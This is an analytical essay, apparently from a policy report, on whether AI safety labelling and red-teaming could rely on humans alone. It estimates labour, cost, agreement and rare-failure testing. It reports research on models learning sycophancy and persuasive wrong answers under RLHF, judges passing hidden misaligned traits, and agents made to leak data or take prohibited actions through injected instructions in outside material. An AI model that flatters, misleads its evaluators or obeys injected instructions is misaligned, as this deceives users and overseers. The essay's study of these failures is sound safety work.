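Under the strict reading, the developer would first have to find enough people. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor in a given week, according to an article quoted by beSpacific, and Sacra estimates that Surge has about 50,000 contractors. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with advanced degrees, but far more experts are registered than are working. Mercor's pool of over 300,000 is about ten times its weekly workforce.

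Most of these workers don't work full time. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker who trains AI for 20 hours a week after her day job, and a hospital doctor who does about 10 hours on her days off. If people worked 15 hours a week each, live scoring of agent transcripts would need nearly 42,000 of them for four weeks, more than Mercor's entire weekly workforce. Limits on how long people can safely read disturbing material each day would raise that number.

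Mercor's revenue leads to a similar conclusion. If two-thirds of its $2 billion a year goes to contractors at $85 an hour, they work about 300,000 hours a week in total. Scoring the agent transcripts would take roughly twice the hours they all work in four weeks. Volunteers could not make up the difference. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that its public site, where people compare two models' answers, received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. Even at the higher rate, collecting 5 million scores would take about seven years.

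The workforce could grow, though. Handshake's revenue rose about a hundredfold in a year, so vendors can evidently recruit graduates quickly when developers pay for them. One developer with a large enough budget could probably recruit enough people for one run. Five developers would find it much harder to do so at once, several times a year.

Even an unlimited workforce would leave a delay. Rollouts usually come in batches, and the model can't start the next batch until it has learned from the scores for the last one. With one judgement per rollout, the waiting time is therefore at least

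number of updates × minutes per judgement

Suppose the 5 million rollouts come in 1,000 batches of 5,000. If a transcript takes 30 minutes to read and 5,000 labellers start at once, the run spends 500 hours waiting for labels. That is three weeks if labellers work in shifts around the clock, or more than twelve weeks if they work 40 hours a week. In practice it would take longer, because each batch would take as long as its slowest reader. Hiring another 5,000 people would not help, because every transcript in the batch would already have a reader.

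Expensive hardware would stand idle during the wait. Anthropic spends an average of about $230 million a week on computing for training, research and internal use. If one run used a tenth of that capacity, a week of waiting would waste about $23 million, more than twice the cost of the fixed set of long answers. The developer could recover some of that money by using the hardware for other jobs between batches, but the run would still take just as long.

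The developer could reduce the wait by making fewer and larger updates, scoring only a sample of the rollouts, or letting the model continue training while scores for earlier batches come in. It could also give up live scoring and use direct preference optimisation on pairs that people rank each week. Most developers would probably choose the last option, so the live-scoring figures are the cost of preserving current practice rather than what developers would spend.

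Meta collected a million comparisons in 14 weeks, or roughly 71,000 a week. At that pace, the 600,000 judgements in the fixed set would take more than eight weeks. A small team would be far slower. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and worked for about nine months.

### Why labels go stale

A preference comparison ranks answers from a particular version of the model. In the wifi example, training on the labels stops the model from recommending the hacking app, but the model may then develop a new fault, such as refusing and then explaining which router settings are easiest to break. The old comparisons contain no example of this fault, so they provide no direct evidence that it is wrong. A reward model will still score the new answers, but as training continues, it has to extrapolate from old answers that resemble them less and less.

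Meta dealt with this by collecting labels in rounds and using newer versions of the model to write the answers. For the image and video data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it updated the pool of models every week. AI feedback makes such rounds much easier to repeat, because a model can label the new answers right away.

Labelling also gets harder with each round. As Llama 2 improved, labellers more often found the two answers they were comparing about equally good. Suppose each labeller has an 88% chance of choosing the better answer, as in the earlier wifi calculation, and the labellers judge independently. A majority of three then picks the better answer about 96% of the time. If the answers are so similar that each labeller has only a 55% chance, a majority of three is right about 57% of the time, and the developer would need around 300 labellers to reach 96% again. Rather than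 pay for that many labels, a developer would discard the close pairs or accept noisy labels, and either way it would learn less from each hour of work.

Old labels remain useful. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* notes that comparisons collected separately from the model's own learning are easier to obtain, more diverse, and can often improve results. A model that has learned not to recommend the hacking app must also keep avoiding it. A developer could therefore keep a large permanent set of labels for familiar harms and spend most of its new labelling on the current model's mistakes. This would reduce the weekly bill, provided people have already found those mistakes.

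### Specialists and less-spoken languages

Some comparisons need a biologist or security engineer, and hiring more general labellers does not remove that need. Most adults can see that a hacking tip is worse than a refusal, but far fewer can tell whether a laboratory protocol includes the step that would make a virus more dangerous, or whether an agent's change to a program leaves a way in for an attacker.

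If 20,000 of the 200,000 comparisons need such a specialist, and three specialists spend seven minutes each on every one, the work takes 7,000 hours. At the dermatologist's rate of $250 an hour plus overhead, that costs about $2.6 million, a small sum for a large developer. But if each specialist can spare ten hours a week, the developer needs 175 of them for four weeks, and must trust all of them with material that could help someone build a weapon. Better pay may attract specialists from other work, but training new ones takes longer than a run.

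The developer could use one specialist per comparison instead of three, or reserve specialists for the pairs that general labellers find difficult. The second option is risky because a general labeller may not realise that a dangerous protocol is difficult to judge.

Labels are also hard to collect in many languages. Of the roughly 240,000 votes that *Chatbot Arena* had received by January 2024, 77% were on English conversations and 5% on Chinese ones. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese, all widely spoken, each had less than 2%, or fewer than 4,800 votes in about nine months. Paid recruitment would reach more speakers of languages such as Khmer than a volunteer site does, but it would still be hard to find Khmer speakers who can judge a virology protocol, and a user can ask for one in Khmer as easily as in English.

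### Relabelling when the policy changes

Developers revise their safety policies, and a revision can make old labels wrong. Suppose a developer used to instruct its model to refuse all questions about dangerous doses of medicines, and now wants it to answer nurses and worried parents. Every comparison in which a labeller correctly preferred to refuse such a person now trains the model against the new policy. If the developer can't use AI feedback to relabel these comparisons, it has to rewrite the instructions, retrain the labellers, find the affected comparisons and pay people to judge them again.

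If the change affects a tenth of the 200,000 comparisons, and three people spend seven minutes on each affected comparison, the new judgements take 7,000 hours and cost about $0.9 million. A keyword search would find many of the affected comparisons, but would miss questions that describe the pills without naming them. A thorough search, with one person spending 56 seconds on each of the 200,000 comparisons, would take another 3,100 hours and cost another $0.4 million. Two hundred full-time labellers could finish the search and the new judgements in a little over a week, once the new instructions were ready.

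Skipping the search to save money would leave too many outdated labels in the data. Suppose the developer corrects only a quarter of the affected comparisons, so that three-quarters still favour the refusal. A reward model that fits these labels will give the refusal a 75% chance of being preferred. By the earlier formula, the refusal's score is then about 1.1 points higher than the helpful answer's (ln 3 ≈ 1.1). Reinforcement learning would keep pushing the model towards refusing, even though under the written policy it should now answer.

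If labellers recorded their reasons, a developer that later dropped a rule could look up every label that relied on it. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, recording reasons raised the time per harmlessness judgement from about one minute to six. For the fixed set of short answers, the extra work would cost about $6.6 million, the same as sixteen full searches. The developer would recover this cost only if it changed its policies often or used the reasons for something else, such as training new labellers.

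Some old comparisons can't be corrected by relabeling. If one answer refuses the nurse's question and the other gives a careless dose, neither meets the new policy, and reversing the label would make the model worse. The developer needs a new answer, from a person or the current model, before anyone can make a useful comparison.

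## How accurate human safety judgements are, compared with AI judgements

A reward model applies labellers' mistakes to requests the labellers never saw, as happened with the evasive answers at Anthropic. The damage depends more on whether the wrong labels err in the same direction than on how many there are.

Suppose tired labellers compare the two wifi answers and 30% of them choose the hacking tip by accident. By the earlier formula, the refusal still scores about 0.85 points higher (ln(0.7/0.3)), so training still moves the model towards refusing, only more weakly. Now suppose one answer contains a false but persuasive claim, and 65% of labellers prefer it to the truth. The false answer scores about 0.62 points higher, and training makes such answers more common. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of accidental errors, but it also makes the reward model reproduce more reliably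 any mistake that most labellers share. Comparing people with AI judges therefore requires knowing which mistakes each makes consistently.

### How often labellers agree

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most labels are the same. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health safety, an AI judge agreed with one human annotator on 86.8% of replies. But both marked most replies as harmful and would have agreed on about 80% of them by chance, so κ was only 0.33.

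On clearer tasks, AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators and an AI judge decide whether responses broke a given rule. The people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76) and with the AI judge 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71). On 80 safety examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. Both samples are small. *IndicSafe* (2026) used a larger sample of 3,000 answers in South Asian languages and reports a κ of 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as "ambiguous" and "unsafe".

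People agree less on borderline cases. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled requests that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Their agreement (κ) was 0.55, and 27.5% of the requests switched between harmful and harmless. Even so, a classifier trained on the new labels did slightly better on other data than one trained on the old labels.

Agreement also falls when a label takes more work to decide. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check model answers for ten types of error. On a scale similar to κ, agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused a reasonable request, which is easy to see, but 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error, which may take ten minutes to find.

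None of these figures measures accuracy, because the AI judge and the annotators would agree perfectly even if they all misjudged an answer in the same way. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which are rare in safety work.

### Errors and differences of values

Labellers may disagree because one of them is wrong about a fact they could look up, such as whether a dose of paracetamol is dangerous. They may also disagree because they want different things. For example, they may agree about the dose but disagree about whether a model should tell it to an anonymous user, which a reference book can't settle.

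One way to test whether labellers' disagreement comes from error is to give them more information and see whether they agree more. In the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors compared reviews of faulty programs. They agreed more when they also had a description of the known bug, so some of their disagreement without it was probably error.

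Other differences seem to depend on who is judging and what they think the job is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked at conversations in which a user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships. Voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the answer that validated the claim, by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators from five countries, working on a data set designed to capture diverse values, leaned slightly the other way (−2.3 points). The two groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so the contrast can't be attributed to values alone.

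Majority voting corrects independent errors, but it handles differences in values badly. If 60% of labellers want the model to give the dose and 40% want it to refuse, the answer scores 0.4 points higher than the refusal. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards answering everyone, instead of answering 60% of the time. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, recommends clear guidelines and written reasons for rankings. Guidelines can make labels more consistent, but this is partly because the developer has already decided which values to apply, much as it does when it writes principles for an AI judge.

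### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in human labels. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then estimated how each feature changed the chance that a labeller preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

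For each of 266 misconceptions, a second experiment compared answers that corrected the user with one that agreed convincingly. To make the test hard, the researchers chose the agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, and might have done worse judging replies to their own.

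These results don't show that people alone were at fault. The Claude 2 reward model had learned helpfulness from people but harmlessness from AI judgements, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since weakened the case against human labels. In 41,783 conversations or comparisons from three data sets, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the multi-country data set. In all three, the most common result was a tie. The margin was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing isn't a fault in those cases. A model might still learn from such labels that agreement in general brings reward.

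Even a slight preference can matter after heavy training, because training favours whatever scores well. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to flatter, then used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of its 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, while with a perfect judge of truth it would have been about 25%.

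OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Users are poorly placed to report this fault. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

AI judges can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into marking criteria, and trained a small model on its scores. Criteria that emphasised a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, and values picked at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. But these criteria, like written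 principles, are easier to change than the habits of several hundred labellers.

### Confident answers

People also mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, without telling the crowdworkers who annotated the answers. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers and checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers.

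Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. That could be because good answers tend to sound assertive, so the comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias. When crowdworkers gave a single overall score, a refusal lowered it far more than a factual error did. A model that declines to say whether two medicines are safe together, because it lacks the information, could therefore score lower than one that guesses. Fewer than 1% of the answers were harmful, so the study can't show how well crowdworkers notice danger.

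*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern after training. With RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

### Wrong answers that training has made persuasive

The most worrying possibility is that training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and programming problems, all with known answers. The 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and the 10 students who could program had 10 minutes. Both groups judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

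RLHF made people approve the model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people judged correct.

| Task and source of the training score | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

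The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. Having more people evaluate each answer would not have helped. If each evaluator independently has a 65% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of three approves it about 72% of the time.

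Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original training. The software cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward models did not receive the stories. A model in that position can only guess and then argue well. When they gave both models the full story, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

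The study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces wrong answers that people accept, but its findings about people are more reliable. Whatever led the model to write those arguments, people with a time limit accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers about the stories. The time limit probably explains much of this, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. A developer that gave labellers enough time would get better judgements, but would pay for several times as many hours.

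Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in deployed systems, where developers trained on feedback from users instead of paid labellers. A developer that could no longer afford enough labellers might use its users' votes instead, which would make the problem worse.

### People working with an AI critic

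OpenAI responded to the limits of human judgement by giving labellers help. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in answers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that the bugs' locations were known. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example.

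CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors. For mistakes a model had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues stress that the contractors were typical of those who labelled ChatGPT's training data, and that some people could surely beat CriticGPT. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required.

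The critic also found faults in finished labels. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, people checked the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When second labellers reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating substantially in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the critic had selected which answers people reviewed. But that selection is very useful when there are millions of labels and few reviewers.

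CriticGPT's main weakness was reporting bugs that did not exist, which could lead a labeller to reject a good answer. People using it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer false bugs than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved labels, so they did not show that better critiques lead to a safer model. They also warn that a critic model may introduce consistent biases of its own.

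Under the middle reading of the ban, labellers could not use such critiques to produce training labels, even though a person would make every final decision. This loss is probably greater now than it would have been in 2024, because both the critics and the answers they check have improved while the labellers have not.

### Where AI judges go wrong

An AI judge may favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge showed some self-preference, but the amount varied by judge and by measure. A GPT model called Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competitors, yet gave that answer fewer points than other judges did. Terra evidently scored all answers strictly, but scored other models' answers more strictly than its own.

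Some apparent self-preference is simply poor judgement. A model that gets a problem wrong may not recognise the mistake in anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore subtracts a baseline:

self-preference = P(judge favours its own wrong answer) − P(judge favours an equally able model's wrong answer)

If a judge favours its own wrong answers 40% of the time and a similar model's wrong answers 35% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

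Being told who wrote an answer can also influence a judge more than the answer's content. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges worked blind. When selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

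Self-preference, an AI judge's bias towards its own answers, is a limited problem in AI feedback. The judge usually compares two answers from the same model, so it can't prefer one because of which model wrote it. The bias matters more when a developer tests its model against a competitor's or compares AI-written answers with human ones.

Shared blind spots are harder to remove. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour their own answers and those of models that function similarly to them. Suppose the judge and the model have both learned from the same insecure programming examples. The model writes insecure code and the judge approves it, whether or not the judge knows which model wrote it. A judge from another developer might help, but only if it had learned something different.

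AI judges are also sensitive to presentation, including an answer's length and the order in which they see the two answers. Developers can reduce the effect of order by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Some of their other errors resemble human ones. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) found that an AI judge gave a model credit for stock phrases of sympathy and for questions about a user's feelings that the model had never asked. The judge seemed relatively weak on conversations about suicide, where an overly lenient label could do the most harm.

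### Hidden traits in training data

An AI judge might also pass on traits that nobody can see in its labels. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. For example, when a "teacher" model with a preference for cats writes sequences of numbers, a "student" model trained on them sometimes acquires the same preference, although the data never mention cats.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect appeared only with additions of certain sizes, and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. In one experiment that tested for a fondness for wolves, the student model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the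 same opening instruction as in training, compared with 9% before training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in about 13%.

But other researchers have found similar effects with the kinds of data that AI judges produce. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge passed traits to a neutral student through preference labels. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task were enough to pass on part of a visual preference.

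*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that scores can do the same. The student wrote meaningless syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred a certain animal scored them. The student's own preference moved towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. Some meaningless texts become slightly more probable when the student's preference shifts towards the animal, so if the judge happens to score those texts higher, training on the scores also shifts the preference.

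These experiments used deliberately biased judges and a harmless trait, fondness for animals, so they don't show how much an ordinary judge would pass on in frontier training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a result closer to a safety problem, in which subsets of ordinary preference data, selected with a model's help, made students more sycophantic or misaligned. The effect reached students that were different models from the teacher. A developer could therefore pass on a trait without AI writing any text, by letting a model choose which existing comparisons to use.

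### Which faults a human-only rule would remove

The middle reading would keep AI judges' self-preference, and their sensitivity to order and labels, out of the preference data. It would also block the most direct ways for hidden traits to pass from one model to the next, provided the rule covered AI that selects data as well as AI that labels it. Supporters of a ban could fairly cite this as a reason for human labels, since they worry that each generation of models shapes the next in ways nobody can inspect. But reward models would remain legal, and they usually start as language models, so their scores might carry traits too. Only the strict reading would rule that out.

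Neither reading would correct people's preference for flattering, confident or persuasive answers. The reward model would still learn this preference, or, under the strict reading, the model would learn it directly. The rule would also forbid AI critiques, which can expose the mistakes this preference causes.

People and AI judges are most useful together when they make different mistakes. Suppose labellers miss 30% of harmful answers and an AI judge also misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of the harmful answers get past both. If they miss exactly the same answers, 30% still do. The real figure is probably in between, since both can be fooled by a confident tone, but a person is unlikely to share all of a model's blind spots. The price is more false alarms, and over-refusal if the developer trains on them. Today developers can choose this combination, and a human-only rule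 would take it away. (Whether human labels would lead to worse safety scores in the finished model is a separate question.)

### Labellers who secretly use AI

All of this assumes that human labels come from humans. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Using keystroke records and a detector of AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

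This estimate dates from 2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that it may not apply to tasks for which language models are less convenient. But models have since become much better at judging answers, and workers still have a reason to use them because they can finish more tasks in an hour. Mercor has detected contractors using AI, which suggests that the practice has spread beyond the lowest-paid crowdwork.

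If the same share of labellers copied a model's choices, 198,000 to 276,000 of the 600,000 judgements in the earlier fixed set would come from AI. With three labellers per comparison, about 25–44% of comparisons would have at least two labellers copying. If those labellers used the same model, its choice would be the majority choice.

Ordinary quality checks could make this worse. Developers often look for labellers who disagree with the others, but people who copy from the same model agree almost perfectly, so an honest labeller who notices a fault the model missed would look careless. Monitoring keystrokes also does little to detect copying, because a preference comparison may take only a single click.

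Secret AI feedback is also worse than open AI feedback. A developer that openly uses an AI judge knows which model it is and what principles it follows, but knows neither when a labeller secretly pastes answers into a chatbot. Any bias or hidden trait in the chatbot then enters the data labelled as human feedback, and the labeller may also have sent a dangerous laboratory protocol to another company.

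The surest remedy is to have labellers work in supervised offices, on computers without internet access. That could work for a few hundred full-time staff, but it would be far less practical for a hospital doctor who labels for ten hours on her days off. It would also stop honest labellers from looking up facts.

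## Finding rare failures with human testers

Labels can only correct faults that someone has found. If a ban kept AI attackers out of testing as well as training, people would have to find the faults themselves, and their success would depend largely on how rare the faults are.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and each test conversation is an independent trial. The chance that testers see at least one failure in n conversations is

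P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, this reaches 95% when n is about 3/p (because ln 20 ≈ 3.0). The table below assumes five minutes per conversation, which is realistic for short chats. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) found that crowdworkers could complete at least ten attack conversations an hour.

| Failure rate | Conversations needed | Hours of testing | Failures in a billion conversations |
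|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 | 1,000 |

About 156 full-time testers could do 25,000 hours of work in four weeks, which a large developer could afford. Finding a one-in-a-million failure in the same time would take ten times as many testers. If the developer gave up on finding it, the failure would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Whether 1,000 failures matter depends on the harm, since 1,000 rude replies are a nuisance but one correct recipe for a nerve agent could be a disaster.

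The same rule limits what a developer can conclude from a test that finds no failures. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to a million failures in a billion conversations.

These numbers are optimistic. If testers miss 30% of the failures that occur, they need about 430,000 conversations instead of 300,000. The developer also has to test again after each repair, because the conversations that exposed the fault came from the old version of the model. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired model fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, testers would need another 300,000 conversations without a failure.

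Human attempts are also not fully independent. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some filled in the same template repeatedly to finish more tasks. Suppose testers hold 300,000 conversations but try only 30,000 ideas, ten times each. If the model's failure depends only on the idea, the repetitions add no information, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000.

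### Searching instead of waiting

Red-teamers look for failures and adjust each attempt in light of the last, but the rule also assumes that they meet failures by chance, as ordinary users do. If a tester's skill raises the chance of a particular failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per attempt, about 3,000 attempts are enough, and two people could make them in less than four weeks. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each crowdworker was and found that some were far better than others at getting harmful replies.

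Human red-teaming helps only with failures that testers think to look for. Testers may be worse than ordinary users at finding other failures. A red-teamer who spends the day asking about weapons will never discover that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's records while tidying a spreadsheet. The crowdworkers in the 2022 study made no attacks involving computer code, although the models had learned partly from code. When the researchers informally attacked the models themselves, they found a class of successful attacks missing from the crowdworkers' data.

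Searching also doesn't show how often a failure will happen in normal use. If an expert breaks the model on the 200th attempt, users might do the same every hour or never. Jones and colleagues note that methods which optimise for a failure can find examples too rare to come up in practice, yet miss others by searching in the wrong place. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs an estimate of how often failures will happen, as well as a list of them.

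### Forecasting failures that a test did not show

Testers can sometimes estimate how common a failure will be without seeing it. A model's output is partly random, so a query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. In most tests the developer tries each query once, sees a refusal, and can't tell whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

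Their method measures this probability for every query in a small test, then looks at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

The researchers fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed each one, then extend the line to rarer queries. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three distributions, and the researchers argue that the Gumbel distribution fits here.

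Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query should then have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 queries, and about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60, among 100,000. An ordinary test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, but the developer could predict that wider use would turn up a query that elicits a failure about once in 60 tries.

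Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful but imprecise, since with a forecast of 1 in 60, the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6. Across all test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were below the true value, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

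Failures can also be likely when no single query is very dangerous. If users send 500,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%. The same method can forecast this overall chance.

Human testers could write 900 queries in about 75 hours at five minutes each, but somebody would still have to measure the probabilities. In the easiest version, the developer calculates how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence. This requires no judge, but it misses the same instructions worded differently. In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and used a program to search for a keyword, such as an ingredient. A keyword search would be legal even under the strict reading, but no keyword reliably identifies deception or bad medical advice.

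If people judged the answers instead, 100 answers to each of 900 queries would take 1,400 hours at 56 seconds per answer. That is feasible, but the 3/p rule now applies to each query separately. With 100 answers per query, testers have a good chance of detecting a failure only if its probability is about 3% or more. To detect a failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance, they would have to read about 30,000 answers to the same query.

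The forecasts have limits however the developer measures the probabilities. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, which a Claude model had written, but real attackers change their approach when it fails, and users find new uses for a model. The researchers also tried forecasting power-seeking and self-preservation, but mostly with short multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the safe option there might still behave badly as an agent. Forecasting is therefore most useful for extending a good test to more queries of the same kind, and somebody still has to make sure the test covers the right kinds.

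### Why coverage multiplies

Coverage is harder for people than volume, because a model can fail in one setting and behave well in another. Consider a modest plan to test 20 kinds of harm in 10 languages, with 5 sets of tools and 3 lengths of conversation:

20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 combinations

Testers would need 900,000 attempts to make 300 in each combination, which is enough to detect a failure rate of 1%. At five minutes each, these attempts would take 75,000 hours, and the longest conversations would take much more than five minutes. Detecting a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in every combination would take 900 million attempts.

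Testers could reduce the work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Two hundred well-chosen combinations would include every harm in every language, every language with every set of tools, and so on. With 300 attempts at each, the work would fall to 5,000 hours. This is a sensible compromise, but it could miss a fault that needs three or more conditions at once, such as one that appears only when a user asks for dangerous advice in Khmer, late in a long conversation, with a model that can browse the web.

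The choice of tools can greatly change the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, in which people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. Participants either attacked in conversation or placed malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. The table gives the paper's figures for the percentage of sessions in which an attack succeeded.

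| Kind of violation | Attack in conversation | Attack through outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Average over all violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Testers who only chatted with these agents would have judged them several times safer than they were. These are 2025 models, and developers have since trained their models against such attacks, but the result is still a good reason to test each route of attack separately.

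Testing in many languages also faces the same shortage of speakers as labelling. Ganguli and colleagues recruited only people based in the United States, who could presumably have covered few languages other than English well. The list of harms to test for is uncertain too. Reviewers in their study could label an attack with up to two of 20 topics, but often chose "Other".

### Human and model attackers in 2022

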